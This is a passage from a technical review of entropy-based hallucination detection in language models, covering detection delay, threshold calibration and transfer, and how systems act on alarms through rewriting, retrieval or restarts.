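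This difference can make the signal look weaker than it is. When every hallucinated token counts equally, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs at each position, weighted by the number of tokens at that position. The median span was six to eight tokens long, depending on the model. If all spans had seven tokens, with an AUROC of 0.8 for the first token and 0.52 for each of the other six, the overall AUROC would be 0.56.

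However, the 0.8 may overstate how well entropy identifies false claims, because correct details can be uncertain too. The first token of a span often introduces a new detail, while most correct tokens continue a word or phrase already begun. A fairer comparison would use only the first tokens of true and false details. Detectability also varied widely between responses.

PREWARN would count an alarm on the first false token as a detection, because the alarm does not come before the error starts. But entropy can be computed before the system chooses that token, so the alarm could still prevent the error. Snel and Oh did not test whether the tokens before a span also carry a signal.

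Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, examined the tokens before an error in a model that reasons about images. They aligned 763 incorrect responses by Qwen3-VL-8B at the first hallucinated token and, for comparison, picked a random position in each of 465 correct responses. At the onset of hallucination, entropy rose by an average of 0.245 from the previous token, compared with 0.012 at the random positions. The differences over the 20 tokens before the onset were much smaller, and entropy dropped sharply right after it. This pattern suits a detector that reacts immediately, but is little evidence of a warning several tokens ahead.

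The controls in this study have a similar weakness to those on RAGTruth. A random position will often fall in the middle of a phrase, while a false claim usually starts at a point where several continuations are possible. Errors were also concentrated in the first fifth of the response, but the random positions were spread evenly.

Deng and colleagues also found that correct responses had higher entropy than incorrect ones throughout, the opposite of what Ding and colleagues found in mathematics. An alarm set off by high overall entropy would therefore have flagged correct responses more often than incorrect ones, even though entropy jumped where the errors began.

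### How long a detector takes to react

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures the delay between the first hallucinated token and the alarm. It treats the onset as a change point, the moment when a stream of measurements starts to follow a different pattern. Engineers use the same approach in quality control to detect when a process goes wrong.

The approach suits RAGTruth because hallucinated tokens come in runs. After a correct token, the chance that the next one is hallucinated is about 0.4%. After a hallucinated token, it is about 91%. A detector can therefore gain by adding up weak evidence from neighbouring tokens, which the cumulative-sum rule does:

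S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[p₁(X_t) / p₀(X_t)])

Here X_t is the set of measurements for token t. The probability of those measurements is p₁(X_t) if the text is hallucinated and p₀(X_t) if it is correct. Tokens that look correct lower the sum S_t, but it can't go below zero, so a long stretch of correct text can't push it low enough to hide a later error. The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold h. If h is 5 and each hallucinated token adds 0.8, an error that begins when the sum is zero will trigger the alarm at its seventh token.

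The true values of p₀ and p₁ are unknown, so Itkin trained a recurrent network, which reads the text in order and keeps a running memory of it, to estimate the probability p̂_t that each token is hallucinated. The rule then becomes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[p̂_t / (1 − p̂_t)] − k)

where k lies halfway between the average log-odds for correct tokens and for hallucinated ones. Itkin compared this rule with simpler detectors, setting each threshold to give one false alarm per 100 correct tokens:

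| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with cumulative sum | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent detectors caught less than a third of the errors, with an average delay of 11 to 13 tokens for those they caught. Itkin also calculated an average that includes the misses, counting the delay for each miss as the number of tokens left in the response. That average was 56 to 66 tokens.

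Even a delay of 11 tokens is long for this kind of error. Half of the hallucinated spans in RAGTruth are at most about five to eight tokens long, so the model will often have finished the false phrase before the alarm goes off. The limit on false alarms is also loose, since it allows more than one per error-free response of average length.

With so many false alarms allowed, some onsets will be caught by luck. Suppose a response has 120 tokens and the hallucination starts at token 60. An alarm that goes off at random, on average once per 100 tokens, has a 25% chance of first going off at or after the onset, with an average delay of 27 tokens in those cases. The linear classifier's results are close to this. The recurrent detectors caught about as many onsets as the random alarm would, but their much shorter delays show that they were responding to the errors. A random reference like the one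 in PREWARN, computed on the actual responses, would make the comparison exact.

Itkin compares the delays with a theoretical minimum. If each hallucinated token provides D nats of evidence on average, and false alarms are γ tokens apart, no detector can have an average delay much below

ln(γ) / D

Itkin estimates D at 3.5 nats, so for γ = 100 the minimum is 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The trained network extracted only 0.78 nats per token. Most of its advantage over the linear classifier came from scoring individual tokens better rather than from accumulating evidence over time.

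These results are weak evidence about entropy alone, because the detectors use 33 measurements for each token. Twenty are text statistics, such as whether a word appears in the source, and seven come from a model that checks whether the source supports a sentence. The other six concern token probabilities. According to Itkin's companion paper on the same measurements, those probabilities come from TinyLlama, a small model that did not write the responses. TinyLlama's entropy had an AUROC of only 0.551 for single tokens. The support scores apply to whole sentences, so a live monitor might have to wait for a sentence to end before using them. If the experiment gave every token the score of its finished sentence, the measured delays are too short.

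The experiment doesn't measure early warning either, because Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. An alarm three tokens before a false claim could be ideal for preventing the claim, but Itkin would assign it the maximum delay.

### A test for contradictions in stories

Li and colleagues called entropy an early-warning signal for contradictions in stories, but measured it only in the erroneous passages. A version of PREWARN could test the claim with the same Qwen models.

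The researchers would generate new stories and save the full next-token distribution at every position. Two people would then check each contradiction, confirm which of the conflicting passages came later, and independently mark the first token that conflicts with the earlier text. That token can be hard to identify. For example, a story might say that Dorian has blue eyes and later give him and his twin "matching emerald eyes". The first conflicting token could be "emerald", but if the story has already given the twin emerald eyes, the error arguably begins at "matching". An alarm on "matching" would come before the error under the first reading but coincide with it under the second, so the annotators would need a rule for such cases before they start.

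Each contradiction would also need a matched correct detail as a control. The researchers would compare entropy over, say, the 50 tokens before each contradiction with entropy over the 50 tokens before its control. They would exclude the onset from this comparison and report its entropy separately. If entropy rose equally before both, the rise would show only that the model was about to write a specific detail.

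The early-warning rate would need a time limit. PREWARN counts any alarm before the onset as a warning, even one thousands of tokens earlier. In a 5,000-word story, such an alarm would barely help an editor find the contradiction. The test could count only alarms in the 100 tokens before the onset and set the threshold on separate stories to allow, for example, one false alarm per 1,000 tokens. Random alarms at that rate would fall within the 100-token window for about 9.5% of contradictions, or about 38 out of 400, with a standard deviation of about 6. A signal that gave warnings for 60 of the 400 would be clearly better than chance, although it would still miss 85% of them.

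A test should examine both high and low entropy as possible warnings, since a model that has lost track of an earlier fact may be confident in the wrong one. Results for nearby and distant conflicts should be reported separately, because there may be a warning for one and not the other.

Finally, researchers could go back to several points before each contradiction and have the model write 20 new continuations of the story from each. If the contradiction appeared in one of the 20 that started 50 tokens before it, but in 18 of the 20 that started five tokens before it, then it became likely somewhere between those two points. An alarm before it became likely would leave time to avoid the error by resampling. If the contradiction remained rare until its first token, there might be nothing earlier for an alarm to detect.

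## Setting a threshold and moving it to another model or task

The test proposed for stories would allow one false alarm per 1,000 tokens. Any monitor in real use needs such a limit, and its developer has to find the threshold that meets it. A threshold that works for one model and one kind of text may flag far too much, or almost nothing, when either changes.

### Choosing a threshold from correct text

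The usual method needs only text without errors. A developer scores a held-out sample of correct passages, decides what share of those passages the alarm may flag, and picks the threshold that flags that share. The developer then counts false alarms on fresh text, because a threshold always partly fits chance features of the sample used to set it. De Negri and colleagues applied these steps to whole responses in PREWARN.

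Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a precise version of this rule, based on "conformal p-values". If a developer has n correct passages and a new passage has score t, then

p = (1 + number of correct passages that score at least t) / (1 + n)

The alarm goes off if p is no greater than the allowed false-alarm rate. With 999 correct passages and an allowed rate of 5%, a new passage triggers the alarm only if at most 49 of the correct ones score at least as high. With n correct passages, p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), so an alarm with an allowed rate of 0.5% would never go off if there were only 99.

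If new correct text resembles the calibration sample, this rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average, but the threshold from any single sample can give a higher or lower rate. With 200 correct passages and a 5% budget, the true rate has a 95% chance of being between about 2.5% and 8%. With 2,000 passages, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. These figures assume the passages are independent. Passages from one story share a subject and style, so 2,000 passages from ten stories give a much less certain threshold than 2,000 passages from different stories.

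The way a developer selects correct text can also bias the threshold. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli sampled 20 answers to each question and counted the question as error-free if at least 18 were close enough to a reference answer. This leaves out correct answers to questions that the model often gets wrong. The model is probably less certain of those answers, so an alarm calibrated this way could flag more of them than its false-alarm limit allows.

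When errors are rare, a developer can calibrate a threshold on unlabelled text. If a share γ of the calibration passages contain errors, the share of all passages above any threshold differs from the share of error-free passages above it by at most γ. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* uses this bound to justify calibrating without labels. For example, if 0.8% of passages contain errors, a threshold that flags 10% of all passages and half of the wrong ones flags 9.7% of the correct ones, which is close enough to 10% for most purposes.

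### What a budget costs when errors are rare

A 10% false-alarm rate can sound tolerable until someone counts the alarms. In the stories that Li and colleagues studied, their checker reported 2.13 contradictions per 10,000 words for Qwen3-30B. Divide those words into 500 passages of 20 words, and suppose that each contradiction occupies one passage. An alarm that catches half of the errors and flags 10% of the sound passages would give the results in the first column below. The checker found only 55% of the errors that the team planted, so the second column divides the error count by 0.55:

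| Per 10,000 words | Errors as reported | Corrected for missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with an error | 2.13 | 3.87 |
| True alarms | 1.07 | 1.94 |
| False alarms | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| Precision | 2.1% | 3.8% |

An editor would have to read about 50 flagged passages to find one or two contradictions. Almost doubling the number of errors hardly changes this, because sound passages would still outnumber wrong ones by more than 100 to one. To catch half of the errors and have half of its alarms be correct, the detector could flag only about 0.4% of the sound passages. Under the normal-distribution model used earlier for the story figures, this would require an AUROC of about 0.97.

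A weaker alarm can have high precision where errors are common. The detector in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), which uses a model's internal activations, flagged 56.9% of wrong answers and 29.7% of right ones on a set of science questions. Its precision was 85.2% because the test had three wrong answers for every right one. If it flagged errors and correct text in the stories at the same rates, its precision would be about 1.5%, using the corrected error count.

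The error rate can also vary widely between subjects. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) had four small models answer questions in three subjects and found a 37-fold difference between the highest and lowest error rates. A developer who promises users a certain precision therefore has to measure the error rate in each subject.

### Converting false-alarm rates

Researchers state false-alarm rates per token, per passage or per response, and the same percentage means very different things in each case. These are the expected numbers of false alarms in 10,000 tokens of error-free text:

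| Stated rate | False alarms in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 100 |
| 10% of 25-token passages | 40 |
| One per 1,000 tokens | 10 |
| 5% of 1,000-token responses | 0.5 |

For the last row, the count is the number of flagged responses. A response-level limit is much stricter than it looks, because a single token above the threshold flags the whole response. If tokens were independent, an alarm that flags 5% of correct 2,000-token responses could flag only about one token in 39,000.

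False alarms tend to cluster, especially with a sliding average, so 100 flagged tokens might give an editor only 10 or 20 places to check. That number depends on how the software merges neighbouring alarms, so a developer has to use the same merging rule during calibration and afterwards.

### A limit on the errors that get through

A company may care more about how many wrong answers reach its users than about false alarms. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied systems that withhold an answer if its uncertainty is too high. They used held-out questions to choose the loosest threshold that kept the error rate among released answers within a target, such as 10%, then measured the error rate on new questions.

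An alarm can meet a 5% limit on false alarms by flagging 5% of answers at random. But no threshold can meet a target error rate for released answers if too many of the most confident answers are wrong. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, three entropy-based scores (average surprisal, semantic entropy and a probe that estimates semantic entropy from the model's activations) could not bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system withheld nearly every answer. When the target was strict, the error rate on new questions was well above it.

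Adding a second probe, trained on labelled answers to predict correctness, usually brought the error rate closer to the target, but it did not reliably help semantic entropy on the hardest questions, which were medical. Phillips and colleagues tested only short answers, from four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In long text with rare errors, the target would have to be much stricter. A story in which 0.8% of passages are wrong meets a 5% limit even if nothing is flagged.

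### The calibrated entropy score

One way to make a threshold portable is to express uncertainty relative to what is normal for a given model and task. Researchers at the bank JPMorganChase propose such a measure, the calibrated entropy score (CES), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. A developer collects responses that a person or another model has judged correct and pools the entropies of all their tokens. This gives a reference function F₀(z), the share of those tokens with an entropy of at most z. For a new response,

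CES = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

The score is between 0 and 1, and a high score is a sign of error. Suppose 70% of the reference tokens have an entropy of at most 0.5 bits, 90% at most 1 bit, 98% at most 3 bits and 99.9% at most 5 bits:

| Response | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy | CES |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 bits | 3 bits | 0.83 |
| B | 0.5 bits | 5 bits | 0.84 |
| C | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.94 |

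The much higher spike in B barely changes the score, because both maxima are already near the top of the reference distribution. This happens more often in long responses. If tokens were independent, F₀ of the maximum would average m/(m + 1) for a correct response of m tokens, which is 0.91 for ten tokens and 0.999 for 1,000. CES therefore ranks long responses almost exactly as mean entropy does.

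The team tested CES on ten models and eight sets of questions, with up to 500 responses for each of the 80 combinations. CES had a median AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.652 for both perplexity and mean entropy, and 0.562 for response length. Its AUROC ranged from 0.50, for Llama 2 7B on questions people typed into Google, to 0.79, for Llama 3 8B on short arithmetic problems.

CES was also very robust to mistakes in the reference. Replacing half of the reference tokens with tokens from wrong answers changed the median AUROC by only 0.0002. This result offers limited reassurance because the reference has little influence on ranking. F₀ never reverses the order of two mean entropies or two maxima, and affects only how the score combines the mean and the maximum. It has much more influence on the score's value, and therefore on how many correct responses exceed a fixed threshold.

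The paper describes CES as comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold, but none of its experiments sets a threshold on one model and counts false alarms on another. The paper also uses the same responses to build each reference and to test the score. Building a new reference for each model should correct for a general rise or fall in entropy, but this is itself a form of recalibration.

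To choose a threshold, the paper recommends setting aside labelled responses and finding the one that catches the most errors within the false-alarm budget. It also proves an upper limit on the false-alarm rate:

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)²)

Here m is the number of tokens, μ₀ is the average entropy of correct text, μ is the mean entropy at which the alarm goes off, and d is the vocabulary size. Entropy is in nats. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and μ set 0.2 nats above μ₀, the formula guarantees a rate below 5% only for responses of about 5,000 tokens or more.

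In a simulation, the team drew token entropies at random from the pools for correct and wrong answers. Error rates were about 30% to 40% at ten tokens and below 0.1% at 1,000. Real long text is unlikely to give such good results, because the simulation draws every token in a wrong response from the "wrong" pool, while a 1,000-token answer with one false date has perhaps three such tokens. The real answers in the tests were short, with medians of 4 to 15 tokens.

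### Ranking can hold when the threshold fails

A signal can separate errors from correct text equally well in two settings and still need a different threshold in each. Suppose the entropy of correct passages averages 1 bit, that of wrong ones averages 1.3 bits, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. A threshold of 1.38 bits flags 10% of correct passages. The following table shows what happens if a new model's entropies are all 0.3 bits higher or lower and the developer keeps the old threshold:

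| | AUROC | Correct passages flagged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.76 | 10% | 39% |
| All entropies 0.3 bits higher | 0.76 | 39% | 76% |
| All entropies 0.3 bits lower | 0.76 | 1% | 10% |

In both cases, setting a new threshold using correct text from the new model would restore the original rates. If the ranking gets worse, no threshold can restore them.

A threshold's false-alarm rate can rise well above its target on new prompts, as a study of another kind of alarm shows. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 ordinary prompts from a curated collection. On Llama 2, the rate stayed close to 5% for other prompts from that collection. On real users' prompts, one detector's rate was 11.6% to 27.2% across four models, because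 harmless prompts from real users scored higher than the curated ones. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 8%.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar failure in an alarm that compares texts to judge whether an AI agent is behaving safely. During calibration, the threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. On legitimate requests with new wording and new source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. It was also so strict that it caught only one of the first model's 19 real failures, compared with 11 before calibration. Neither of these alarms uses token entropy, but entropy also depends on a prompt's wording, so a developer has no reason to expect an entropy threshold to be more stable.

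### Changes of model and sampling settings

Published averages suggest that one entropy threshold can't work for every task. Correct maths solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.26 bits per token, while the two Qwen models' stories averaged 1.07 and 1.14. A threshold of 0.5 bits might suit the maths model but would flag most of the text in the stories. The models and sampling settings also differed, so subject matter isn't the only reason for the gap.

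The CES experiments show how much the ranking can vary between models, since the team built a new reference for each combination. These are the AUROCs for six of the models:

| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Google queries (NQ-Open) | School maths (GSM8K) | Short arithmetic (SVAMP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
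| Llama 2 7B | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Model size has no consistent effect on the strength of the signal. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the largest model has the weakest signal on trivia but the strongest on school maths. Some of these differences are noise, because GPT-4.1 made few mistakes on short arithmetic, where the standard error is 0.08. When one model scores another's text, the results also depend on the scoring model, as their spread on HalluEntity showed.

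Cherif found that three of six detection methods, including semantic entropy, gave higher error scores to correct responses than to wrong ones in models with only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. An alarm based on reversed scores would perform worse than chance at any threshold, so a developer needs at least a few labelled errors from each new model to check that wrong responses score higher.

Changing the temperature can also require a new threshold, even if the software measures entropy before applying the temperature. A lower temperature still changes which text the model writes, and therefore the distributions whose entropy is measured.

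The CES experiments can't isolate the effect of temperature because the models and the settings both differed. The open models always picked the most probable token, while the commercial ones sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and returned only 20 candidates per position. The commercial models had a higher median AUROC on Google queries (0.68 compared with 0.56) and a lower one on short arithmetic (0.67 compared with 0.73).

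Entropy can also drift as a response gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes research from 2020 in which entropy per token rose as models wrote more. Yang and colleagues found that it fell in more recent models. Either way, a threshold set on short answers, or on the openings of long ones, could have a different false-alarm rate several thousand tokens later. Developers should calibrate on text as long as the text they plan to monitor, and check the false-alarm rate separately for the beginning, middle and end.

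### Changes of language and subject

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested whether error detectors work in a new language or on new questions. Six models answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. The models also answered HalluScore, a set of Arabic questions on subjects such as science, religion and Arab culture. GPT-4o labelled the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a sample. For each model, the team trained a small classifier on summaries of its token probabilities, hidden states and attention patterns.

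One version of the classifier used only token probabilities. These are its AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 0.64 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.64 | 0.57–0.72 |
| English TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.57 | 0.45–0.67 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | English TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.51–0.64 |
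| HalluScore | HalluScore | 0.57 | 0.41–0.70 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.63 | 0.53–0.82 |
| HalluScore | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.41–0.71 |

The classifier lost about half of its small advantage over guessing when the language changed, even though the questions were the same. New subjects had mixed effects. Classifiers trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than those trained on HalluScore itself, possibly because most HalluScore answers were wrong, leaving few correct ones to learn from.

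These results don't apply directly to raw entropy. A trained classifier can lose accuracy because it has learned the wrong weights for the new language, but raw entropy has no learned weights. Its AUROC in Arabic doesn't depend on where a developer set the threshold. A threshold chosen on English text would probably still fail in Arabic, because Alansari and colleagues found that token probabilities were systematically lower in Arabic than in English. A surprisal limit, for example, would flag more correct text in Arabic.

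They compensated for this difference by rescaling each language's measurements separately before testing across languages. A live monitor could do the same only after collecting a batch of text in the new language.

The results for Qwen2.5-14B, with all three types of measurement, show a threshold failing while the ranking holds. The team computed F1 at a fixed cut-off, a predicted error probability of 0.5:

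| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | F1 at the fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScore | HalluScore | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | HalluScore | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| HalluScore | Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.70 | 0.54 |

On HalluScore, the classifier trained on the other questions ranked answers almost as well as the one trained on HalluScore itself, but its F1 was less than half as high. On Arabic TruthfulQA, the classifier trained on other questions had the better F1, although its AUROC was no higher. The likely cause is the difference in error rates. Qwen's errors seem to have been a minority on Arabic TruthfulQA and a majority on HalluScore, so a classifier trained on Arabic TruthfulQA rarely predicts a probability of error as high as 0.5. A new cut-off could correct much of this.

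Silma, an Arabic model, had the reverse problem. A classifier trained in English had an AUROC of 0.43 on Silma's Arabic answers, which is worse than chance, compared with 0.79 for one trained in Arabic. Its F1 was still 0.77, compared with 0.82 for the Arabic-trained classifier. Most of Silma's Arabic answers were wrong, and a detector can then get a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. Checking a transfer therefore requires looking at the AUROC and the false-alarm rate separately.

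### Recalibrating after a change

A developer can check most changes cheaply before labelling any new text:

1. Record everything that affects the signal: the model version, tokenizer, prompt template, temperature, truncation, number of candidates, and whether the software measures entropy before or after temperature. Treat a change in any of them as a reason to check the threshold.
2. Run the old threshold on about 500 new passages from as many different documents as possible. When errors are rare, the share it flags is close to the false-alarm rate. If the budget is 10%, chance will usually keep this share between about 7% and 13%.
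3. If the share falls outside that range, choose a new threshold from the scores of correct passages produced under the new settings. If errors are common, label the passages first.
4. Check that errors still score higher than correct text. With 50 labelled errors, an estimated recall of 50% has a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. At the corrected rate for Qwen3-30B's stories, finding 50 natural errors would take about 130,000 words, so a developer may have to add some planted errors. If the ranking has become much worse, replace the signal, since a new threshold can't repair it.
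5. Count false alarms again on documents that played no part in choosing the threshold, and report the rate with its unit and sample size.
6. Repeat the count for each language, subject and range of lengths that matters to users. An overall rate of 5% could combine 2% in English with 20% in Arabic, and in that case each language needs its own threshold.

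## Acting on an alarm

When a signal crosses its threshold, a system can rewrite the doubtful passage, abandon the attempt, look up a source, restart the conversation or warn the reader. All of these take computation or someone's time, and some can damage text that was already correct.

### Cutting back and rewriting

REWIND, the method for which Ding and colleagues measured entropy in maths solutions, rewrites a solution from a point just before an entropy peak. It builds on Power Sampling, which cuts a solution at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and uses the model's probabilities to choose between the old ending and the new one. The model writes each solution in up to 16 blocks. After each block, the system makes ten random cuts and then one guided by entropy:

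1. It finds the token with the highest entropy in the solution so far.
2. It looks at the peak and the five tokens before it, and moves to the one where entropy rose most from the previous token. The peak may come after the choice that caused the trouble, so a cut at the peak could leave the mistake in place.
3. It moves back to just after the nearest newline, full stop, comma, dollar sign or closing bracket, if there is one in the preceding ten tokens.
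4. The model rewrites everything after that point.
5. The system compares the two endings over the length of the shorter one and keeps one of them.

With the team's sampling settings, the rule for the last step simplifies to

chance of keeping the new ending = min(1, C_new / C_old)

where C is the product of Σ p(v)⁴ over the positions compared. This sum is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability. It is 0.656 for the concentrated distribution A from the earlier examples and 0.035 for the more even distribution B. If the endings differed only in that the new one had B where the old one had A, the system would keep the new ending about 5% of the time. The rule therefore favours confident text, including confident errors.

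REWIND has no alarm threshold. It makes its guided cuts in every solution, even a correct one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, with the token counts that Ding and colleagues report for this model:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated, relative to one solution |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 66.8% | 1 |
| Most probable of ten solutions | 73.0% | about 10 |
| Random cuts only | 72.6% | 8.84 |
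| REWIND | 77.6% | 9.26 |

REWIND gained 5 points over random cuts while generating 4.8% more tokens, not counting the extra passes that only compute entropy. Across three small models and five benchmarks, the gain ranged from 0.5 to 10 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where 10 points is three of only 30 problems.

In 7.6% of the MATH500 problems, the model made a confident error without a clear entropy spike. In another 14.8%, REWIND found an unstable point but the rewriting never produced a correct solution. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from unsuccessful rewriting rather than a missing signal.

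### Abandoning weak attempts

Another way to improve accuracy is to have a model solve the same problem hundreds of times and choose the most common answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, reduce the cost by abandoning attempts in which the model becomes unsure. They define confidence at a position as

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k) / k

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the k most probable tokens. Confidence is high when one token dominates, because the other candidates then have very low probabilities. With k = 4 and natural logarithms, A scores 2.63 and B scores 1.51.

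The system averages confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. For each problem, the model first completes 16 attempts, and the system records the lowest window average in each. A strict version sets a threshold that about 10% of these attempts would pass, and a lenient version sets one that about 90% would pass. The system then abandons any new attempt as soon as its window average falls below the threshold. The system weights each finished attempt's vote by that attempt's confidence, and stops when one answer has 95% of the vote or after 512 attempts.

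On AIME 2024, the strict version raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 86.7% to 92.5% and used 78% fewer tokens than ordinary voting. For Qwen3-32B on a Brown University contest, it used 56% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.4%. Across three models and four contests, it used 44% to 85% fewer tokens.

It is less clear which part of an attempt is best to monitor. Fu and colleagues found that confidence in the first 10% of the tokens was a poor predictor of whether the answer would be right. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), which scores confidence at each reasoning step, reports that confidence at early steps separated right attempts from wrong ones better than confidence at later steps, because it eventually rose in wrong attempts too. The two studies measure confidence differently, so a developer would need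 to test both approaches on the model in use.

You can abandon an attempt without knowing which line is wrong, so a wide window is good enough. But the method needs many attempts and a final answer to vote on, and a long report or story has no such answer.

### Looking up a source

A system can also respond to uncertainty by searching for information. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version, FLARE. The model drafts the next sentence, and if any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold, the system searches for documents and the model uses them to rewrite the sentence. The reader never sees the draft, so an alarm that comes after an error can still keep it out of the final text.

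Searching with the draft itself could spread the mistake. If the draft wrongly says that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, the search may return pages about that university. FLARE therefore either removes the improbable words from the query or turns them into a question, such as which university Biden attended. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, FLARE matched or beat systems that searched every 16 tokens, every sentence or only once.

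Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, argue that waiting for an improbable token is often too late. They examined 100 answers from DRAGIN, a later system that also considers how important each token is, and found that it searched too late in about 33 of them. Their own method triggers a search when entropy changes direction or speed sharply:

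change = H_{i+2} − 2H_{i+1} + H_i

If entropy goes from 0.5 to 0.6 to 1.5, the value is 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1). If entropy then drops back to 0.5, the next value is −1.9 (−1.0 − 0.9). The method uses only the size of each value, so without smoothing it would react more strongly to the end of a one-token spike than to its start. To limit such reactions, it averages each value with the previous one, giving less weight to whichever is more unusual.

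The team tested the method on four sets of questions that often require several facts. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| When the system searched | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.257 | 0.310 | 0.285 |
| Once, at the start | 0.271 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| Every few tokens | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.245 |
| Every sentence | 0.285 | 0.314 | 0.260 |
| When token probability was low (FLARE) | 0.236 | 0.295 | 0.217 |
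| When entropy changed sharply | 0.344 | 0.420 | 0.376 |

FLARE did worse than no search at all on these three models, which suggests that a badly timed search can cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

*L-RAG* (2026) decides only once whether to retrieve documents, by averaging entropy over the first few tokens of an answer. If the average is too high, the system retrieves documents and starts the answer again. This takes little compute, but it can't respond to uncertainty that first appears later in the answer. Entropy triggers also react to harmless uncertainty, which, as *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, makes it hard to tell when a search would help.

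### Restarting a conversation

Models often do worse when a user gives instructions bit by bit instead of all at once. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) treats a jump in entropy as a sign that a model has lost track of such a conversation. The system subtracts the average token entropy of the previous reply from that of the current one. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt and answers it in a new conversation.

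The team set a threshold for each model using about 80 examples from school maths problems, then kept it for every task. The tests covered programming, database queries, calls to software functions, captions for data tables, and maths. These are the average scores out of 100:

| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| In parts | 44.3 | 51.4 |
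| In parts, with all earlier parts repeated each time | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| In parts, with ERGO | 71.8 | 75.6 |

The resets may not explain all of this improvement. GPT-4o had about one reset per 51 parts, and a question had about six parts, so there was about one reset per eight or nine questions. At that rate, resets could have changed the outcome of at most 12% of the conversations, but the average score rose by 24 points. Resets may have been much more frequent on some tasks than on average. Khalid and colleagues also took the scores for runs without ERGO from an earlier study, so other differences between the two sets of runs could have contributed.

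Each reset takes two extra model calls. The new prompt includes only what the user wrote, so it drops any facts or decisions that appeared only in the model's replies. This would be a serious problem in a long story collaboration, where the model may have invented most of the characters.

### Is it the signal or the extra computation?

Extra attempts, searches and resets can improve answers even when their timing is arbitrary. To show that the signal helps, a study has to compare extra work triggered by the signal with the same amount of extra work at random or fixed points.

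Ding and colleagues make the cleanest comparison. They added one extra cut per block to the ten random ones and varied only its position:

| Position of the extra cut | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No extra cut | 72.6% |
| After a random punctuation mark or newline | 73.2% |
| At the entropy peak | 74.2% |
| At a random point just before the peak | 75.2% |
| At the largest rise just before the peak (REWIND) | 77.6% |

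An extra cut at a random place accounts for only 0.6 of the 5 points. The other 4.4 come from using entropy to choose the place, but this figure is uncertain because REWIND's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The result also depends on small design choices. Accuracy fell to 74.0% when REWIND could cut after more kinds of punctuation, and to 73.6% when it could look up to 20 tokens before the peak. If the team chose the final settings using the same problems, the gain on new problems could be smaller.

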